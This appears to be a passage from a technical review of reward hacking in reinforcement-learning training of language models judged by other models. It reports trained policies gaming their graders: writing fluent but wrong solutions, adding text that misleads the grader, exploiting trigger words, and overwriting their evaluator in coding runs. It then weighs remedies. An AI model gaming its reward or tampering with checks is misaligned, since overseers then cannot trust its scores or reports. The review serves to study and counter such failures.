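Some policies show no gain in true quality before they start exploiting the grader's errors. Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, trained Qwen2.5 policies with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters on GSM8K, using GRPO without a KL penalty. The graders were language models that read the problem and the solution but had no answer key. Wang measured accuracy against the true answers on 200 new problems. The table shows three of the graders and a control run that used the true answers as the reward.

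| Source of the reward | 0.5B policy: accuracy | 0.5B policy: answers accepted | 1.5B policy: accuracy | 1.5B policy: answers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (before training) | 0.33 | | 0.61 | |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.09 | 68% → 100% | 0.43 | 78% → 99% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.25 | 57% → 91% | 0.59 | 69% → 90% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.33 | 47% → 58% | 0.61 | 66% → 78% |
| True answers | 0.32 | | 0.65 | |

Across all 12 pairs of policy and grader, average accuracy never rose more than 0.04 above its starting value during training. In a larger test of 500 problems, the control run, which used true answers, raised the bigger policy's accuracy by 0.054, so that policy could have improved with a better reward. The smaller policy's gain in the control run was too small to distinguish from zero, so its flat curve is not evidence against the graders.

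The policies learned to write fluent solutions that contained a mistake. The 7-billion-parameter grader accepted one in which every step was right except the last sum, which gave 5 + 8 + 28 as 31.

Graders that were better at telling right answers from wrong ones before training ended up accepting fewer wrong ones, and within a model family the larger grader did better. Wang also tested whether a grader fails sooner when it has less of an advantage over the policy, but in two comparisons planned in advance, the grader with the larger advantage failed sooner. With only 12 pairs, the experiment could not statistically separate the two explanations.

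### Can a policy fool the gold grader too?

Wang's gold reward came from answer keys, but in open-ended tasks it usually comes from another model, which has errors of its own. Gao and colleagues give an example with the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" The best of 10 responses was "A sponge", which the gold model scored at 0.48. The best of 30,000 was a confused answer about potholes, which the gold model scored higher, at 0.55.

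Gao and colleagues say that their experiments do not capture the gap between the gold labels and what people want. They also left out policies that actively manipulate the grader, because they thought their models were too weak to do so. They warned that their formulas might no longer hold for models that could. Raychev and colleagues' gold model agreed with Reddit readers' votes on only 79% of story pairs, and nobody measured how often it agreed with people on the policies' own stories.

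*Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) reports a policy that received much higher scores from the gold grader than its answers deserved. The gold grader was gpt-oss-120b, a large open model. The researchers trained smaller Qwen3 models to imitate its 0-to-9 scores, some giving only a score and others reasoning first. They then used GRPO to train three policies, each with 4 to 8 billion parameters, with the smaller graders' scores as the reward.

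For graders that gave only a score, the results resembled Gao and colleagues' curves. Most policies reached the training grader's top score of 9, while their gold score rose and then fell. A larger grader raised the peak and delayed the fall, but neither it nor a KL penalty prevented the fall. Rubrics written by the gold model made the grader agree more closely with that model, but the gold score still fell.

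With the reasoning graders, both the grader's score and the gold score kept rising. The gold score rose slowly for the first 700 to 1,000 steps and then much faster. Judging by the curves alone, reasoning graders appeared to have solved the problem.

But when the researchers read 100 responses from a Llama-3.1-8B policy, they found that it consistently avoided the task and added text that misled the grader about the quality of its responses. Rewriting the gold grader's instructions to warn against this did not help.

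The trick also worked on a different grader that used different prompts and a different way of scoring. On the creative-writing part of the benchmark Arena-Hard-V2, GPT-4.1 preferred the policy's responses to Gemini 2.0 Flash's 89.6% of the time, which placed this small model above Gemini 2.5. On the benchmark's hard prompts, the figure was only 39.1%, though another policy, trained with a grader that compared pairs of responses, reached 86.2%. The other two starting models did not do as well in the main experiment. GPT-4.1 and gpt-oss-120b are well behind current models, but both were far stronger than the policy whose responses they overrated.

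The training graders had learned from the gold grader's written reasoning as well as its scores. When the researchers trained the reasoning graders on the scores alone, the gold score fell again, as it did with the simpler graders. At the 4-billion-parameter size, the two versions agreed with the gold grader almost equally well before training (85.9 and 85.1, where 100 is perfect agreement).

One explanation is that a grader that copies the gold grader's reasoning also copies its blind spots, so a policy that exploits them can score well with both graders. The experiment does not test this explanation directly, but the explanation would also account for why Raychev and colleagues' reasoning graders, which never saw their gold model's reasoning, produced an ordinary downturn.

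Gupta and Joshi list hacking of the gold grader as an open problem. A rising gold score is strong evidence that true quality is improving when the score comes from answer keys, but much weaker evidence when it comes from a model that resembles the training grader. In Liu and colleagues' runs, the only warning in the curves was that the gold score suddenly began rising faster late in training.

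## Do remedies for random error also work on consistent error?

Remedies for random error mostly don't work on consistent error. With random errors, the reward still favors the right behavior on average, so the remedies strengthen the reward or train for longer. A consistent error changes which behavior the reward favors, so strengthening the reward makes the policy learn the wrong behavior sooner. Remedies for consistent error must either add information that the training grader lacks or limit how far the policy can follow the grader's mistakes.

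### Grading the same response again

Suppose a score is the response's true quality, plus a bias $b$ that the grader adds to every response of a certain kind, plus fresh noise with standard deviation $\sigma$. Averaging $k$ gradings gives

$$\text{bias} = \frac{b + b + \dots + b}{k} = b, \qquad \text{standard deviation} = \frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{k}}$$

Averaging nine independent gradings of the same answer reduces noise from 0.3 to 0.1 but leaves a bias of 0.2 unchanged. Language models change few of their verdicts when they grade the same answers again, so there is usually little noise to remove.

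A majority vote can make a trigger more reliable. A trigger that fools the grader in 80% of gradings fools a majority of five 94% of the time. In the arithmetic runs by Egashira and colleagues, the policy partly recovered when the trigger "python" worked only 80% of the time, and voting could prevent that recovery. Voting weakens only triggers that fail more often than they work.

#### Using several graders

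A majority vote among different graders can remove an error that only one of them makes. If a trigger fools only one of three graders, the other two outvote that grader, but if it fools two, the error remains.

Eisenstein and colleagues found in *Helping or Herding?* (2023) that ensembles of reward models reduce reward hacking but do not eliminate it. In *Multi-Reward Hacking* (2026), Li, Woo and colleagues attribute the remaining hacking to systematic errors that the ensemble members share.

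Recent language models used as judges also make correlated errors. By the formula for correlated errors, nine judges that reduce noise only as much as about two independent judges have an average correlation of about 0.44. Gupta and Joshi report that smarter ways of combining the votes closed at most 11% of the gap to independent voting in one study. In another study, a method that models the judges' shared biases beat majority voting on most benchmarks and neutralized two strings known to fool judges. Neither study included policy training.

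### Correcting for known error rates

If a developer knows the false positive and false negative rates, a *backward correction* can undo their average effect on the reward. El Mansouri and colleagues replace the grader's reward $r$ with

$$\hat r = \frac{r - \text{FPR}}{J}$$

With a false positive rate of 20% and a false negative rate of 10%, an accepted response gets a reward of 1.14 and a rejected one gets −0.29. A correct response then earns 0.9 × 1.14 − 0.1 × 0.29 = 1 on average, and an incorrect one earns 0.2 × 1.14 − 0.8 × 0.29 = 0.

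GRPO cancels this correction because subtracting the mean removes the shift and dividing by the standard deviation removes the scale. El Mansouri and colleagues therefore either use Dr. GRPO, which skips the division, or divide by an estimate of the true rewards' standard deviation.

Under Dr. GRPO, the corrected advantages are the uncorrected ones divided by J. If all prompts share the same pair of error rates, this is the same as taking larger steps and multiplying the strength of the KL penalty by J. The correction restores the balance between the reward and the penalty that the noise had upset, but it adds no information about any response.

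Cai and colleagues also propose a *forward correction*, which reweights the updates and needs only the false negative rate (FNR). One such weighting gives accepted responses +FNR and rejected ones −(1 − FNR). A right response then gets an average weight of (1 − FNR) × FNR − FNR × (1 − FNR) = 0, and a wrong response gets −J. Egashira and colleagues describe the correction as effectively a change in learning rate.

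#### What the corrections gain

The first three rows show El Mansouri and colleagues' results with artificial flips, and the last row is for a real reward model, AceMath-7B-RM, which rejects 39% of correct answers.

| Policy and benchmark | J | Clean rewards | Uncorrected | Corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B, GSM8K | 0.3 | 74.3% | 62.2% | 68.3% |
| Llama-3.2-1B, GSM8K | 0.7 | 65.7% | 59.8% | 71.0% |
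| Qwen3-4B, MATH | 0.3 | 52.2% | 24.9% | 31.6% |
| Llama-3.2-1B, GSM8K, real reward model | 0.59 | | 52.5% | 59.2% |

Some of these gains may be chance. The corrected Llama run with artificial flips beat clean training by 5.4 points, which removing the grader's errors cannot explain by itself. El Mansouri and colleagues also applied the backward correction under ordinary GRPO, where it has no effect according to their own analysis. With one real reward model, accuracy fell from 76.5% to 72.8%. They read the drop as evidence that the standard deviation needs correcting too, but if the backward correction has no effect there, the 3.7-point gap shows how much two runs can differ by chance.

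The rates must also be estimated. El Mansouri and colleagues set aside 20% of the training problems and altered the numbers in half of the correct answers to create wrong ones. These altered answers may not resemble the policy's own mistakes. Cai and colleagues instead send a sample (about 10%, according to Gupta and Joshi) of the answers that a rule-based grader rejects to a small language model during training. When the grader rejected right answers in certain formats, the forward correction raised the score from 20.4 to 31.2. With real graders, Cai and colleagues' corrections raised scores by 1.2 to 2.8 points.

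#### Why the corrections fail on wrong answer keys

In *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Zhu and Kang gave the forward correction the true noise rates, but it still did no better than plain GRPO when half of the answer keys were the model's own wrong answers. On the database queries with human errors, it did worse than GRPO with one model, and policies trained with the correction stayed 5.1 to 16.3 points below those trained on data with the errors fixed.

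Suppose, for example, that half of the keys are wrong, and on those prompts the grader rejects every right answer and accepts 20% of the wrong ones. J is 1 on the prompts with right keys and −0.2 on the others. The overall error rates are 50% false negatives and 10% false positives, so the overall J is 0.4 and the backward correction multiplies every advantage by 2.5. Because 2.5 is positive, the correction strengthens each push without changing its direction. The push towards right answers on prompts with right keys grows from 1 to 2.5, and the push towards wrong answers on the other prompts grows from 0.2 to 0.5.

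The same is true of a trigger. An accepted response gets the same corrected reward whether its answer is right or merely contains the word "crystal".

### Learning only from rejections

Sometimes a grader's rejections are reliable even though its acceptances are not. For example, a program that fails a test is wrong, but one that passes a few tests may still be wrong. In *Negative-Only Policy Optimization for One-Sided Verifiable Rewards*, Xu, He and colleagues (2026) train only on the rejected responses. Their method makes these responses less likely, and weakens this penalty once a response has become much less likely than under a reference model. It skips any group of responses in which none was accepted, because such a group gives no sign of a better alternative.

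Across five benchmarks, Qwen3-4B solved an average of 46.9% of problems at least once in 16 attempts before training, 48.9% after GRPO and 52.9% after this method. This measure does not show how reliably the policy solves a problem. The method also never penalizes an accepted response, so a policy that has learned a trick can keep it.

### Occasional ground truth

A trusted grader does add new information, and a developer can use it on only some training steps. Egashira and colleagues alternated a biased grader with a perfect one. When they used the perfect grader on one step in ten, the runs that had plateaued were merely delayed, and their policies ended up close to those from clean training. In the runs that had collapsed, the same schedule only slowed the collapse, and preventing it required the perfect grader on every second step.

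The trigger usually remained, and the biased grader's false positive rate still rose to 1, because the policies learned to combine the trigger with correct reasoning. Once that happens, the biased grader accepts everything, so all advantages on its steps are zero and only the steps with the perfect grader change the policy. The run then acts like a shorter run with a perfect grader. A trigger that conflicts with solving the problem harms the policy before this point, which would explain why it needs more frequent correction.

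If the trusted grader costs 20 times as much as the ordinary one, using it on one step in ten multiplies the cost of grading by 2.9 (0.9 + 0.1 × 20), and using it on every second step multiplies the cost by 10.5. The choice of which problems get trusted labels can also matter. Gupta and Joshi report that, for policies that learn from their own majority vote, true labels for 20% of the problems prevented collapse when researchers targeted the problems, but not when they picked them at random.

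### Dropping criteria at random

In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang and colleagues try to make a rubric harder to exploit without improving the grader. At each training step, they randomly ignore a share $f$ of each rubric's criteria, keeping at least three, and compute the reward from the rest. They score all 16 responses to a prompt on the same criteria so that the scores are comparable. The grader still judges the full rubric in one call, so the method requires no extra grading.

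Dropout makes the credit from criteria that recur across prompts, such as "well-organized", irregular. But it makes credit for substance irregular too, and the expected advantage of every response, before GRPO divides by the standard deviation, shrinks by the same factor, $1-f$. Any difference has to come from the noise, whose variance for response $i$ is

$$f(1-f)\sum_k w_k^2\,\delta_{k,i}^2$$

where $w_k$ is the weight of criterion $k$ and $\delta_{k,i}$ is how far the response's verdict lies above or below the group average on it. Suppose all weights are 1 and $f$ is 50%. A response that leads its group by 0.8 on one criterion has an expected advantage of 0.4 with a standard deviation of 0.4. A response that leads by 0.1 on eight criteria has the same expected advantage with a standard deviation of only 0.14.

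Dropout should therefore slow down the learning of tricks that satisfy only one criterion. But a template that satisfies many generic criteria looks like a broad improvement, so dropout adds little noise to its score. Yang and colleagues call this argument an intuition, not an established mechanism.

#### What the runs found

The gold grader in these runs costs about 20 times as much as the training grader. Every 20 steps, both graders scored the policy's responses to test prompts it had not trained on. The table compares ordinary training with 50% dropout. The late score is the average over steps 400 to 600.

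| Policy and subject | Peak gold score, ordinary | Peak gold score, dropout | Late gold score, ordinary | Late gold score, dropout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, medicine | 31.2 | 31.5 | 28.2 | 30.1 |
| Qwen3-8B, science | 67.5 | 69.8 | 50.4 | 57.4 |
| Qwen3-4B, medicine | 27.9 | 28.8 | 23.2 | 26.2 |
| Qwen3-4B, science | 63.2 | 63.4 | 41.6 | 43.7 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, medicine | 19.8 | 19.8 | 16.3 | 16.3 |
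| Qwen3-1.7B, science | 50.3 | 52.3 | 34.4 | 37.8 |

Dropout slows the decline but does not stop it. In the 8B science runs, the gold score fell 21.5 points from its peak with ordinary training and 16.4 points with dropout. Dropout helped most in these runs on criteria that call for analysis, such as comparing approaches. The gap between the two methods lasted for two full passes through the data.

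The smaller gains are uncertain. Yang and colleagues ran most settings only once. When they repeated 50% dropout for the 4B medical policy, the late gold score was 23.1 instead of 26.2, and the 3-point gain over ordinary training disappeared. The 7-point gain for the 8B science policy is more credible, partly because dropping 30% of the criteria gave a similar gain of 6.4.

*Block Dropout* deals with rubrics that repeat a requirement in different words. If three criteria repeat the same requirement, dropping each one independently with 50% probability removes the requirement only 12.5% of the time, while dropping the three together removes it half of the time. Block Dropout beat independent dropout by 0.8 to 2.8 points. The largest gain comes from comparing it with the weaker of the two 4B medical runs with independent dropout, and both block runs scored below the stronger one.

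#### Would a biased gold grader bend the curve?

If the gold score falls while the training grader's score rises, the gold grader could be wrong. Yang and colleagues argue, however, that a merely biased gold grader would shift the gold curve by a constant rather than bend it down.

This is correct for a bias that is the same for every response, and also for random errors. If the gold grader's error rates are fixed and its J is positive, its average verdict moves in the same direction as true quality. The average verdicts of two graders that make only random errors can therefore move further apart, but one cannot rise while the other falls.

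A bias that depends on the response can change the shape of the gold-score curve even if the grader stays the same. Suppose the gold grader takes 10 points off any response that reaches the length limit. If the share of such responses grows from none to all while true quality stays at 60, the gold score falls from 60 to 50. In the science runs, every response from late in ordinary training reached the length limit.

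When the two graders' scores move in opposite directions, at least one grader is making errors that depend on the response, but the scores don't show which one. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that the gold grader's errors may change with the policy, and that the curves cannot rule this out. They also note that responses become template-like late in training, which makes a real decline in quality the more likely explanation, though the gold grader may exaggerate its size.

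### Stopping early and staying close to the start

Without dropout, the 8B science policy peaked at 67.5, ten points above the late score with dropout. Keeping that checkpoint would have improved the score more than dropout did at the end of training. The peak score is slightly inflated because it is the best of about 30 measurements on the same test prompts. Finding the peak requires some training past it and either a gold grader or a substitute, such as Mahmoud and colleagues' self-internalization gap.

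Early stopping limits the damage from exploitable errors, but random errors call for more training steps. A KL penalty involves the same trade-off, since Gao and colleagues found that it improved gold reward no more than stopping earlier did. The penalty also lowers the performance level at which a policy trained with a noisy grader settles, and it offers little protection if the grader's errors are heavy-tailed.

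The remedies for the two kinds of error can therefore work against each other. With a KL penalty of strength 1 and no division by the standard deviation, the ideal policy multiplies the odds of an accepted response against a rejected one by $e$, or 2.7. If a developer measures a J of 0.5 and applies the backward correction, the factor becomes $e^2$, or 7.4. The correction helps if the errors are random, but if they come from a trigger, it lets the policy move much further towards that trigger.

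### Better graders and better rubrics

A stronger grader makes fewer errors of both kinds, and in Mahmoud and colleagues' runs it prevented most of the exploitation. It costs more, but a developer can limit the expense by using it only where the cheap grader is weak. Gupta and Joshi report that in Huang and colleagues' runs, rechecking the answers rejected by a rule-based program added 2.3 points and made training 25.7% longer. Rechecking only rejected answers can correct false negatives but not false positives, because the second grader never checks the wrong answers that the first one accepts.

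A developer who knows what triggers a consistent error can target it directly. Gupta and Joshi describe coding runs in which the policy could overwrite its evaluator. Researchers found a direction in the policy's internal activations that tracked this shortcut, and they reduced the advantage of responses that scored high along that direction. The share of responses that used the shortcut fell from 99.9% to 24.9%, and the share of problems solved at the first attempt rose from 1.2% to 12.0%.

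None of this helps if the rubric leaves something out. *Rubric Armor* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) repairs the rubric before training starts. A language model writes a response that meets every criterion but has a serious defect, and a separate judging step confirms the defect. The system then revises the rubric and keeps the revision only if the bad response now loses credit and a review finds the other criteria intact. The process repeats for up to seven rounds. Grading with the repaired rubrics identified the better of two responses 77.1% of the time, against 70.1% for rubrics that the model wrote in one attempt. Policies trained on the repaired rubrics did best in 13 of 15 comparisons. The same language model writes the bad responses, judges them and revises the rubric, so defects that it cannot recognize will probably survive.

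### Finding out which error a grader makes

Before training, a developer can collect responses from the untrained policy, grade each one several times, and have a trusted source label them. Differences between grades of the same response reveal noise that is resampled with each grading. Comparing the grades with the labels gives the false positive and false negative rates, which should be similar for every kind of response if the errors are random.

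According to El Mansouri and colleagues' bound, about 1,800 right and 1,800 wrong responses are enough to estimate J to within 10% of its value with 95% confidence when J is 0.7, and about 3,500 of each are enough when it is 0.5. For any feature that the false positives share, Egashira and colleagues' work suggests also measuring how often the policy already produces it and the feature's conditional advantage. Rare triggers will not show up in such a sample, so it is also worth grading empty answers, generic openings and responses that a strong model wrote to fool the grader.

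| What the measurements show | Likely error | What helps |
|---|---|---|
| Verdicts on the same response vary | Resampled random error | Repeated grading, or more training steps |
| Error rates are similar for all kinds of response and stay steady | Random error | More steps, a weaker KL penalty or a gradient correction |
| The grader rejects right answers in certain formats | Systematic false negatives | A second check on rejected answers |
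| False positives cluster on a few prompts and do not spread | Errors tied to the prompt | Correcting those keys or tests |
| False positives increase and share a feature | Exploitable error | A better grader, regular gold steps, or stopping at the gold peak |
| Verdicts are right, but judges without the rubric prefer earlier responses | Incomplete rubric | Revising the rubric |

During training, a trusted grader should score a sample of current responses at regular intervals, as in Yang and colleagues' protocol. A small sample can be enough to catch a rising false positive rate. With 100 wrong responses and a rate of 20%, the standard error is 4 percentage points, so a rise to 35% would be easy to detect. A second sample should come from the responses with the highest proxy reward, and someone should read those responses as well as count the errors, in case a trick also fools the trusted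 grader.
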